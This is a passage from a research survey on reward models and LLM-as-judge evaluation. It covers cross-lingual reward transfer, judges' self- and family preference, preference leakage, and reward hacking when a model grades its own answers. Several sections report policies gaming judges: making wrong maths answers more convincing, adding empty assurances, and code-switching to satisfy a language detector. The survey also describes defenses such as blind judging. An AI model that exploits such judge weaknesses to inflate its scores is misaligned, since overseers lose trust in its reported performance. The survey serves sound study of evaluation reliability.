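Policies guided by a borrowed reward model won much less often when the reward model in the policy's own language scored the answers than when PaLM-2-L or GPT-4 did. If that own-language reward model has artifacts, it will overrate a policy that exploits them. But it also guided the matched policy, so that policy's answers would score well with it even without artifacts.

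Wu and colleagues also made a more informative comparison, in which they translated each language's ratings data into the policy's language and trained new reward models on it. The new models' preferences came from the same source as those of the borrowed models, but the new models could pick up artifacts in the policy's language. Over the 30 mismatched combinations, the new models had an average win rate of 57.5%, compared with 58.8% for the borrowed ones.

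Most of that 1.3-point gap comes from English. Translating the English data lowered the average win rate from 64.7% to 58.7%, while translating the data for the other five languages changed it by less than half a point overall. Translating the Russian data raised it from 53.8% to 56.0%. The hypothesis doesn't explain this difference between languages. Translation errors could also explain the whole gap, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. *M-Prometheus* (2025), which introduced a set of multilingual judges, also found translated training data ineffective.

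Wu and colleagues fitted a "bag-of-words" model, which ignores word order, to predict each reward model's scores from the words in a text. The words accounted for 65% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.65) when reward models scored texts in their own language and 63% (R² = 0.63) when they scored texts in another.

The paper reports no margin of error for this difference of 0.02. Even if the difference is real, words predict the scores almost as well when the reward model is used in a foreign language, so a policy would have nearly as much to exploit. A good fit also doesn't prove that a reward model has artifacts, since good and bad summaries can differ in their words for legitimate reasons.

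The experiments also involved little optimization. Best-of-64 sampling corresponds to a KL divergence of about 3.2 from the starting policy. The summarization policies trained with PPO moved no further than 4.4, and the Russian ones moved less than 0.2. Wu and colleagues found no clear relationship between this distance and the win rate, and concluded that they had not observed overoptimization. If so, there was little reward hacking that a change of language could have prevented.

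### English reward models that transfer well

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, also found that English reward models did well in other languages, but their explanation does not involve hacking. They machine-translated 86,000 English preference pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They trained two 3-billion-parameter reward models on each version, one from Llama 3.2 and one from Qwen2.5, and tested them on a translated benchmark of answer pairs with known preferences.

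The English reward models were more accurate than the target-language ones in all eight comparisons, by 2.6 to 6.0 percentage points. No policy was optimizing against them, so the gain cannot come from resistance to exploitation. The gain was also uneven across tasks, and in Chinese the English Llama model was 26.7 points better on reasoning but 14.0 points worse on chat.

Hong and colleagues attribute the advantage to how fine-tuning changes a multilingual model's internal representations. They gave each reward model the same passages in five languages and measured how similar the resulting representations were. Training on English changed the original model's representations least, while training on Korean made the representations of the five languages most similar to each other. They argue that the original representations already encode each language well, so a reward model that preserves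 them will generalize better.

The advantage carried over to training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote four answers to each of 10,000 translated prompts, and the answers a reward model scored highest and lowest became the preferred and rejected answers for DPO. In Spanish, Italian and Korean, policies trained with the English reward model did better than those trained with the target-language reward model, and in Chinese they did about as well.

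The comparison favors English, because only the English reward models were trained on text that had not been machine-translated. It still suggests a simpler explanation for the success of a reward model borrowed from another language: the model may have had better training data, or fine-tuning may have damaged it less.

### A test with exact answers

Both studies relied largely on language models to judge the final answers, but answers to maths problems can be checked more reliably. In *Demystifying Multilingual Chain-of-Thought in Process Reward Modeling*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to score each step of a solution, and used the average step score to choose the best of 64 solutions. They trained some on a single language, some on English only, and some on seven languages. All the reward models started from a Qwen maths model, while the policies came from other model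 families.

The table shows the share of chosen solutions with the correct answer, averaged over the seven languages in the training data.

| Policy | Reward model in the same language | English reward model | Seven-language reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 42.5% | 43.1% | 43.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-math | 43.3% | 43.6% | 44.8% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct | 55.1% | 54.9% | 55.6% |

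Same-language and English reward models differed by at most 0.6 points, and neither was always better. As in the study by Hong and colleagues, the non-English training data were machine translations, which, if anything, should have helped the English reward models. Wang and colleagues also used PPO to train the Llama policy with the seven-language reward model. Average accuracy on a second set of problems rose from 56.2% to 58.0%, but accuracy in Bengali fell from 45.2% to 40.4%. They did not repeat the PPO training with a same-language or English reward model, so they did not measure the effect of language mismatch under reinforcement learning.

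### Accuracy lost outside English

These experiments mostly used languages with plenty of training text. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) measured accuracy across a wider range of languages by translating an English benchmark into 23 languages and testing 25 evaluators. Prompted judges' accuracy was 3% lower on average than in English. The drop was more than 8% for reward models that output a number and for models trained with DPO whose own probabilities served as the reward. Average accuracy ranged from 62.8% in Arabic to 68.7% in Portuguese, and was generally higher for languages with more data.

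These figures probably understate the problem because none of the 23 languages is low-resource, according to *Lost in Translation* (2026), a later benchmark that added Kazakh for this reason. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) covered 47 language varieties, with prompts localized by native speakers and answers written directly in each language. Its fine-tuned Qwen3-4B judge predicted which of two answers people would prefer, or whether they would call a tie. The judge was right 82.1% of the time in Turkish but 37.9% in Bangladeshi Bengali, although accuracy did not consistently rise with the amount of data available. Training the judge on English alone made it worse across the 47 varieties, which limits how far the good results with English reward models generalize.

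Whitehouse and colleagues then used the judge to train a policy from the same Qwen3-4B model. Human raters in ten of the better-resourced languages found an improvement of 0.36 points on a five-point scale, while a Llama judge's scores rose by 0.86 in the same languages. The Llama judge was trained on the same human ratings as the judge that supplied the reward, so shared errors may explain part of the difference. Human raters did not evaluate the policy in the other 37 varieties, where the judges may be less reliable.

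### Language as something to exploit

Accuracy on answer pairs does not measure whether an evaluator scores the same content higher in one language than in another. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) compared the absolute scores that eight evaluators gave the same content in 23 languages. The content tended to score higher in languages with less training data. For the four reward models among the evaluators, the rank correlation between a language's score and its share of web text was −0.81. One reward model gave a bad answer −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, though it ranked a better answer above it in both languages.

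A policy can exploit a reward model's bonus for a particular language only if it can choose which language to answer in. If all its answers are in the same language, the bonus cannot change how they rank. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a policy could learn to raise its reward by switching languages, but they did not train one to test this.

Reinforcement learning can change the language a policy writes in. In *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025), a small Llama model rewarded only for correct answers to Ukrainian maths problems almost stopped reasoning in Ukrainian. Its accuracy rose sharply as it reverted to English, so this was not reward hacking. Adding a reward for staying in Ukrainian prevented the switch, but accuracy then improved less.

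Policies can exploit such a reward too. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) describes a policy that mixed English and Chinese words into its reasoning while keeping enough of the required language to satisfy an automatic detector. The language-artifact hypothesis assumes that a policy rarely writes in the reward model's language. That assumption may fail when the reward model is English and optimization is strong.

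### The missing curves

A proper test of the hypothesis would compare overoptimization curves for matched and mismatched reward models, trained on equal amounts of original data in each language. If mismatch protects against exploitation, the gold score should peak later or fall more slowly with the mismatched reward model. Apparently nobody has published such curves.

The closest study is Gupta and Srikumar's *Test-Time Scaling with Repeated Sampling Improves Multilingual Text Generation* (2025), which used two English-trained reward models to choose among up to 100 answers. On open-ended prompts in nine languages, quality as judged by Gemini 2.0 Flash rose quickly and began to level off at around 25 answers for most policies. The study did not compare these reward models with ones trained in the same language as the prompts. Its maximum of 100 answers, equivalent to a KL divergence of only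 3.6, is also far below the 12,500 that Coste and colleagues sampled to study overoptimization in English.

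## Judges that favor text from their own model family

The usual advice is to pick a prompted judge from a different model family than the policy, because a judge may favor its own text (self-preference) or text from related models (family preference). Researchers have measured both many times, but it is hard to tell whether a high score reflects favoritism or the quality of the text.

### Why win rates mislead

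The simplest measure is how often a judge picks its own answer over another model's. But a judge that writes better answers than its rivals should pick its own more often. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, express the problem as a formula:

P(judge picks its own answer) = σ(δ + b)

In this model, a judge picks its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), where δ is how much better that answer really is, b is the judge's bias towards it, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). The judge picks its own answer 73% of the time whether δ = 1 and b = 0 or δ = 0 and b = 1.

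The DBG score is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate an unbiased judge would give them. The unbiased rate is estimated from the combined votes of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, which agreed with human annotators on 74% of 100 test comparisons. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama-3.1-70B, while the three models gave them 54.5%. Qwen therefore slightly underrated its own answers, although its 52.3% alone would look like mild self-preference.

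An incompetent judge can still get a high DBG score without being biased. With Llama-3.1-70B as the opponent, the score was 41.7% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) and 2.1% for the 14-billion-parameter one. If the smallest model's answers deserved to win 8% of the time, a judge that picked winners at random would give them 50% of the wins and get a DBG score of 42%, without any preference for its own text.

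### Correcting for quality

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings to hold quality constant. Nine models answered 596 prompts, three trained annotators rated every answer on up to six dimensions such as completeness, and the same nine models acted as judges. A regression then split each judge's score into parts:

judge's score = leniency + β × human score + γ (if the judge wrote the answer) + λ (if a related model wrote it)

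The leniency term accounts for judges that score everything highly, and β accounts for judges whose scores track the human ratings only loosely. With both accounted for, γ measures self-preference and λ measures family preference. GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own answers, two older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower. GPT and Claude judges also favored other models in their family, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

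The method assumes that judges and humans have the same preferences apart from self-preference. If a judge favors long answers more than people do and also writes long answers, the regression will count this as self-preference. Controlling for length barely changed the estimates, but other differences in style could also be counted as self-preference.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested eleven judges on maths, factual questions and code, where answers can be checked without human ratings. They looked at comparisons in which exactly one of the two answers was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own maths solution, that solution was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own solution was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because a strong model's solution is rarely the wrong one. Writing out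 reasoning before the verdict made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers.

Precise grading criteria do not remove the effect either. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked judges whether code would pass specific tests. They compared each judge's false-positive rate on its own code with its rate on code from unrelated models. GPT-5's rate was 20 times as high on its own code, although 97% of its verdicts overall were correct. One possible explanation is that a strong model's bugs are harder to spot, but the ratio was still between 7 and 15 when they compared only answers of similar grading difficulty. Qwen3 235B's ratio was 0.83, so it showed no self-preference.

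### One answer, eight judges

Having different judges rate the same answer also controls for its quality. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practicing physicians. Each model then ranked all eight anonymous answers to every question. The bias is the difference between the average rank the other seven judges gave an answer and the rank given by the model that wrote it. The average ranks below are calculated from the published win rates and biases.

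| Judge | Win rate it gave its own answers | Average place from itself | Average place from the other seven | Bias, in places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.7% | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.8% | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
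| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

Every judge favored its own answers, by 1.22 places on average. Claude Opus 5 had the highest win rate, but the other judges also put its answers near the top. The two Qwen models had low win rates but ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did.

The sizes of these biases are hard to compare. The other judges already ranked Claude Opus 5's answers second on average, so it could raise them by at most one place, and it raised them by nearly that much. For models whose answers rank low, random errors can look like bias. A judge that ranked at random would put every answer in place 4.5 on average, so a model whose answers deserve seventh place would seem to favor itself by 2.5 places. Random errors could explain part of the small Qwen effects, but not the GPT effects, because random errors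 would not move an answer from the middle of the list to the top.

Ansari and colleagues found that judges disagree about their own answers in a consistent direction. They have not finished the physician review, so their results don't show whose ranking is closer to a doctor's.

### Family preference in a crossed panel

In the medical study, judges ranked their family's two answers an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. That average includes each judge's own answer, so it doesn't separate a preference for related models from a preference for the judge's own text. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested for family preference without having any judge score its own text. Four judges, one each from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families, compared answers from all six pairs of families on 194 prompts, in both presentation orders,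 giving 9,312 verdicts.

The paper first shows how an obvious calculation goes wrong. A model family's support from a judge is the share of comparisons it wins with that judge, counting each tie as half a win.

| Family | Support from its own family's judge | That judge's average support for the other families | Average support from the other families' judges | Corrected family preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
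| Qwen | 62.0% | 46.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Llama | 54.2% | 48.6% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 48.6% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 50.1% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |

Comparing the first column of percentages with the third keeps the answers the same and changes only the judge. By this measure, Qwen and Yi are equally biased. Comparing the first two columns instead gives a bias of 16.0 points for Qwen and −0.4 for Yi, but that calculation mixes favoritism with answer quality, because Qwen wrote the best answers in this panel and Yi the worst.

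The average effect over the four families was 6.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 8.4. Controlling for quality with human verdicts on a subset of the comparisons did not shrink the effect. A rerun with smaller judges at higher numerical precision gave 6.6 points overall, but the estimates for Qwen (3.7) and Llama (3.1) were no longer statistically significant individually.

The 6.7 points may understate the preference, because the analysis counts a case as a tie if the judge changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places, which hides any favoritism in that case. This happened in 55% of cases overall and 79% of cases for the Gemma judge.

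Llama judges show the least family preference across these studies. They had the smallest preference in the crossed panel and none in the regression by Spiliopoulou and colleagues. Pombal and colleagues also found no strong self- or family preference in Llama 4 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with detailed grading criteria. On code, however, the two Llama 4 models wrongly passed their own failures 17% and 34% more often than those of unrelated models. Whether a judge favors its own family therefore seems to depend on the task as well as the family.

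### How much of it is uncertainty?

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) argues that most measured self-preference has little to do with authorship. A model that gets a question wrong is also likely to judge answers to that question poorly, so it may choose its own wrong answer because it cannot tell which answer is right.

To test this, they took questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior and replaced it with another model's wrong or inferior answer. The judge compared each of the two with the same better answer. A judge that prefers its own text should rate its own bad answer higher than the replacement. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong solutions a 54% chance of being the better one on average and other models' wrong solutions 34%, so only 20 percentage points could reflect self-preference. Llama-3.2-3B gave its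 own wrong solutions 31% and other models' 36%, so it showed no self-preference.

Across 37,448 comparisons reproducing four earlier studies, votes for other models' bad answers accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. (The paper's main text and conclusion both describe the percentage this way, but its abstract describes it differently.) About half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant.

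Individual models differed widely from the average. Gemma 2 9B kept about half of its measured self-preference on open-ended instructions, and larger Qwen models tended to keep more than smaller ones. The result also concerns a judge's preference for its own text, not for text from its family. If some of the replacement answers came from models in the judge's family, the method would subtract any family preference along with the effect of uncertainty.

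A follow-up supports the sceptical reading with a task that involves no writing. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200, then rate their own and one another's choices. Seven rated their own choices higher. The difference disappeared after the researchers controlled for the quality of the choices and the strictness of the judges, and dropped two judges that gave nearly every choice the same scores. This does not rule out a preference for familiar wording, because the choices were not in the models' own words.

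The crossed panel suggests that some family preference is real. Uncertain judges choose more randomly, which moves support towards 50%. This could explain why the Yi judge gave Yi 49.7% when other judges gave it 42.1%. It cannot explain why the Qwen judge gave Qwen 62.0% when other judges gave it 54.4%, because more random choices would have lowered Qwen's support. The code results by Pombal and colleagues also suggest a real preference, because GPT-5's self-preference persisted among answers that were about equally hard to grade.

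### Proposed causes

An early explanation was that judges favor text they recognize as their own. In a 2024 experiment with news summaries, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models better at recognizing their own text also favored it more. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 voted for other models' inferior summaries more often than for their own inferior ones.

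Telling a judge who wrote a text can affect its ratings, but the effect is inconsistent. Judges in Chae and colleagues' study rated the same choices 0.29 to 0.57 points higher on a seven-point scale when the label was "your own selection" instead of "another language model", even if the label was false. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the actual model names, the bias fell slightly, by 0.09 places. Most of the bias therefore arises without any label, probably from something in the text.

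One possible explanation, proposed by Wataoka and colleagues in 2024, is that judges favor text that is predictable to them, as their own output is. A model assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, in a text, and predictable text, where these probabilities are high, has low perplexity. In the crossed panel, judges assigned each word piece in text from their own family about twice the probability they assigned in text from other families. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for this in their statistical model, the effect of sharing a family fell by 61%. They do not claim that predictability causes 61% of the effect, since something else could make a text both more predictable and more highly rated.

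Style probably contributes to familiarity. Chen, Wang and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same attractive style before Llama-3.1-8B judged them, and its DBG score fell from 18.7% to 7.2%.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, look at similarity in what models get right and wrong. Their measure, CAPA, compares how often two models give the same answer with how often they would by chance:

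CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If their errors are unrelated, both are right on 64% of questions and they pick the same wrong option on another 1.3%, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. The full version uses the probabilities the models assign to each option.

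Nine judges without an answer key graded free-text answers to 8,707 difficult questions. They gave higher grades to models that were more similar to them, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for the models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate (51% compared with 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions).

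A judge without an answer key has to rely on its own assessment of what is correct, so it will accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. It can therefore favor similar models without any preference for familiar text. Similarity bias is then largely a result of shared errors, which also occur across model families, as in Kohli's panel. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

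### Preference leakage

A policy can also be related to a judge through its training data, because developers often fine-tune models on answers written by a stronger model. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when the model that wrote those answers, or a related model, later acts as the judge. The fine-tuned model may have learned a style and format that the judge favors.

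GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Separate copies of two base models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, were then fine-tuned on each set of answers, and the three large models judged the fine-tuned models against one another.

The preference leakage score measures how far a student's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds its average win rate across the two teachers as judges. The difference is expressed as a percentage of that average, then averaged over both students. If each student wins 60% of comparisons judged by its own teacher and 40% of those judged by the other teacher, the score is (60 − 50)/50, or 20%.

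| Two teachers, also acting as judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Leakage was large in both pairs that included Gemini and close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama, possibly because GPT-4o and Llama have similar preferences and so each favors the other's student about as much as its own. The score can only detect preferences on which the two judges differ.

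Leakage grew with the share of the training data that came from the judge, and was strongest in the smallest students. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mostly pick up surface features such as format. A GPT-4o judge may favor a Qwen policy that learned from GPT-4o's answers, even though the two come from different model families.

### What a bonus does during training

All these studies compare texts from different models. In training, the judge usually compares several responses from one policy, and this changes which kinds of bias matter.

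GRPO rewards a response only for how it compares with the rest of its group. If a judge adds a constant c to every response because it favors the policy's family, the mean also rises by c:

(score + c) − (mean + c) = score − mean

The standard deviation that GRPO divides by does not change either, so the bonus disappears completely. The table shows this for four responses with invented scores, then shows a case where the judge overrates only response A.

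| Response | Deserved score | GRPO signal | Score with +1 for all | GRPO signal | Score with +5 for A only | GRPO signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −1.34 | 3 | −1.34 | 7 | +0.51 |
| B | 4 | −0.45 | 5 | −0.45 | 4 | −1.52 |
| C | 6 | +0.45 | 7 | +0.45 | 6 | −0.17 |
| D | 8 | +1.34 | 9 | +1.34 | 8 | +1.18 |

With the constant bonus, training is exactly the same as with an unbiased judge. When the judge overrates only A, the worst response, training makes A more likely and C, which is much better, less likely. A policy can exploit a judge's bias only if the bias varies between the policy's own responses.

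The same holds for best-of-n, and for DPO when both answers in a pair come from the policy. If one answer comes from another model, the bonus can determine which answer becomes the preferred example.

A judge's bonus for its own family counts in full when it compares a related model with an unrelated one. If the related model deserves 7.0 and the other 7.3, a bonus of 0.5 raises the related model to 7.5, and the weaker model wins. Real gaps between models are often this small. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o was about as large as the self-preference they measured. On a snapshot of the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard, the median gap between neighbors in the top ten was 1.09 percentage points, while Awuni and colleagues measured a family preference of 6.7 points on their own panel.

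Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend subtracting the estimated self- and family preference from a judge's scores. This is useful for a leaderboard, but subtracting the same constant from every response's score would have no effect in GRPO.

A judge probably doesn't give the same bonus to every response from its own model family. On a scale with a maximum, strong responses have less room to rise, so they gain less than weak ones. A lenient judge that can answer only Yes or No accepts some wrong responses it would otherwise reject, but still rejects others. GPT-5's errors in judging its own code were of this type. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking in models trained with such judges, but they did not test this.

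Some of the proposed causes also vary among a single policy's responses, even though those responses all come from one family. Some will be more predictable to the judge than others, and some will contain mistakes the judge would also make. If predictability itself raises scores, a policy could learn to write more predictable text. The studies above compared different models, so they do not establish how strong these effects are among one policy's responses.

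The medical study provides some evidence that a model's favoritism towards its own text varies with how it writes. When a model's answer was twice its usual length, its self-preference was about half a place smaller. In a second experiment, with simulated consultations, self-preference was about 0.3 places larger for conversations of twice the usual length.

Doubling an answer's length also improved its rank by 1.31 places on average across the eight judges, slightly more than the average self-preference. Longer answers may have been better, but how much of that gain they deserved is unclear without the physicians' ratings. If judges from different families overrate length in the same way, changing the judge's family will not stop a policy from exploiting that bias.

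## Training a model on its own verdicts, and whether other families catch the errors

A judge is closest to the policy when the two are the same model. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 70B this way. The model graded its own answers, and the researchers used the grades to create preferences for DPO, repeating the cycle three times. The final model outperformed Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard. But that leaderboard also relies on a language model's verdicts, which may share errors with the trained model's own grades.

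Pan, He and colleagues (2024) found in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* that reward hacking does not require training. GPT-3.5 acted as both author and judge of college application essays. The judge gave feedback and a score out of 10, the author revised the essay, and the cycle ran five times. The judge's scores rose well above those of human readers, who rated the last revision lower than the one before. With GPT-4 in both roles, the judge's scores diverged less from the human ones.

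Another copy of GPT-3.5, which saw each essay without the earlier drafts and feedback, gave scores close to the human ones. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores also became statistically insignificant when the author and the judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts. Because the author and judge were always the same model, these differences must come from what the judge had read. Pan and colleagues did not test a judge from another family.

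### Grading without an answer key

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) used maths problems to measure hacking exactly, then tested whether judges from other model families would catch it. The problems came from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. The policies were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and most results are for the 4-billion-parameter model.

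In each of two rounds, the policy wrote four answers to each of 128 training problems, and the same model graded them without an answer key. If it accepted one answer to a problem and rejected another, the two became a preference pair for DPO. Zhou checked the policy's answers to 1,319 test problems against the correct numbers, which neither the policy nor the judge saw.

The policy had to reply in a short fixed format with its reasoning mode off, so its accuracy was only about 20%. The same model solves 93% of the problems when it can reason.

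Averaged over three runs, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% during training, while the policy's accuracy stayed near 20%. Even if the judge accepted every correct answer, it must have accepted at least (0.72 − 0.20)/0.80 = 65% of the wrong ones before training and (0.94 − 0.20)/0.80 = 92.5% afterwards. In a control experiment that chose the preference pairs using the correct answers instead of the judge's verdicts, accuracy rose by 3 percentage points. The inflated pass rate therefore came from the judge's verdicts, not from DPO itself.

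Self-judging can work much better when the policy is allowed to reason. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, a Qwen3-4B base model wrote out its solutions to GSM8K problems and then judged them. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when the reward was based on the correct answers. It collapsed only when training continued far beyond that point. By then the solutions contained empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Zhou's format may have made hacking appear sooner, because the policy had little room to raise its score by solving more problems.

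### Re-scoring the answers with other judges

Zhou next gave the 4-billion-parameter policy's answers to judges that were not used in its training. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted.

| Judge | Before training | After training | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 9 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 16 points |
| Qwen3-14B | about 56% | 77% | about 21 points |

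The starting figure for Qwen3-14B comes from a separate experiment, so the rise for that judge is approximate. All three judges accepted more wrong answers after training, although the policy had never trained against any of these judges. The policy's answers had become more convincing in general, not only to the judge that supplied the reward.

A judge's final false-positive rate mostly reflects how lenient it was before training. Llama and Gemma both come from a different family than the policy, but Llama accepted 48% of the wrong answers before any hacking took place, and Gemma accepted 76%. Training raised these rates to 57% and 92%, so Llama still rejected 43% of the wrong answers and Gemma only 8%.

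Requiring Qwen, Llama and Gemma to all accept an answer did not help much. Over three runs, the panel accepted an average of 65% of the wrong answers. In one of those runs it accepted 55%, while the strictest judge accepted 57% on its own. If the judges' errors had been independent, the panel would still have accepted 47% in that run. Shared errors, which also limit the benefit of averaging, therefore added 8 points, but most of the problem was that each judge accepted so many wrong answers.

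### Rewards from a Llama judge and from a panel

Training a policy against a judge from another family may expose weaknesses that re-scoring does not, so Zhou trained the Qwen policy on a Llama judge's verdicts and, separately, on the unanimous verdicts of the three-family panel.

With the Llama judge, the final pass rate exceeded the policy's accuracy by 0.40 on average. With self-judging, the gap on a subset of 128 test problems was 0.61. At first sight, the Llama judge was harder to exploit. But the gap also depends on how often a judge rejects correct answers:

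gap = (1 − a)f − am

Here a is the policy's accuracy, f is the judge's false-positive rate and m is the share of correct answers the judge rejects. A judge that rejects many right and wrong answers will have a small gap even if it cannot tell them apart.

The Llama judge was close to this, accepting correct answers only 8 percentage points more often than wrong ones. If that was also true before training, it accepted 48% of wrong answers and about 56% of correct ones. The policy started with about 30% accuracy on the subset, so the initial gap was roughly 0.7 × 0.48 − 0.3 × 0.44 = 0.20. The Qwen judge accepted 65% of wrong answers at the start, so its initial gap was at most 0.7 × 0.65, or 0.46.

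By this estimate, training widened the gap by about 0.20 with the Llama judge and by at least 0.15 with the Qwen judge. The Llama judge's lower final gap therefore seems to be due more to its strictness than to its family. Settling this would require comparing a Llama judge and a Qwen judge that were equally strict before training.

Training against the panel raised its false-positive rate from 41% to 73%. With self-judging, the rate on the same subset rose from 65% to 89%. The panel was still stricter after training, but its rate had risen more. Before training, the panel accepted correct answers 36 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and afterwards only 6 points more often. The policy's accuracy did not change.

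After training against three families at once, a held-out Qwen3-14B judge also accepted 85% of wrong answers, up from 56% before training and higher than the 77% it accepted after self-judging. Training against several families apparently produced errors that were even more convincing to a fourth judge.

A judge's strictness depends on its instructions as well as its model family. When Zhou asked a Llama judge to grade programs under a strict instruction, it rejected every wrong program but accepted only 10% of the correct ones. Under a more balanced instruction, it accepted 92% of the wrong programs and 97% of the correct ones. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) studied judges that check plans and found that Mistral-7B accepted about 71% of wrong plans, while Llama-3-8B's main fault was rejecting correct ones. A developer with a Qwen policy could choose either model as a judge from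 another family, and the two would give very different rewards.

### Answering before grading

Zhou's explanation is that a judge shown an answer tends to assess whether it looks plausible, even if the judge could have worked out the correct answer. When told to solve the problem independently and reject anything uncertain, the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers.

A stricter, commit-first rule reduced the false-positive rate from 71.9% to 1.2%. The judge still saw the policy's answer but had to write down its own before comparing the two, and the policy's answer passed only if they matched. With a Llama judge, the rate under the same rule was 3.5%.

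In a blind version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer. It accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones, both before and after the policy had trained on its own verdicts. The 97% can exceed the judge's overall accuracy of 93% because the problems the policy solves are generally easier.

Zhou then used the blind version as the training reward. Across three runs, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented hacking, but the policy's accuracy stayed roughly the same. Zhou did not use the commit-first version as a reward. That version leaves the policy's answer visible, so a policy could in principle learn to write text that changes the answer the judge commits to.

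The blind version limits exploitation for a simple reason. Let G be the correct answer, A the policy's answer and S the judge's own answer. The judge accepts when S = A. If A is wrong and S matches it, S must be wrong too, so

P(S = A, given A ≠ G) ≤ P(S ≠ G, given A ≠ G)

The left side is the false-positive rate, and the right side is the judge's error rate on the problems the policy gets wrong. If the judge's errors are independent of the policy's, the right side equals the judge's overall error rate, which was 7% for Qwen3-4B. Persuasive writing cannot raise this limit because the judge never reads it, so the policy can benefit only from mistakes the judge would make anyway.

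Without independence, the limit is weaker. Suppose the judge gets a share e of all problems wrong and the policy gets a share w wrong. In the worst case, all of the judge's mistakes fall on problems the policy also gets wrong, so its error rate on those problems is e/w. With e = 7% and w = 80%, that is 8.75%. If the policy improves until w = 10%, the worst case rises to 70%. Some overlap is likely, since problems that are hard for one model are often hard for another.

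The measured rate of 1.2% was well below the 7% limit because a false positive requires both models to give the same wrong number. This protection is weaker for multiple-choice questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a benchmark question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Relying on the judge's own answer can also penalize correct answers. In Kim and colleagues' leaderboard data, a judge that used its own answers as the key underestimated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were mistaken. A policy trained with such a judge would lose reward for answering those questions correctly.

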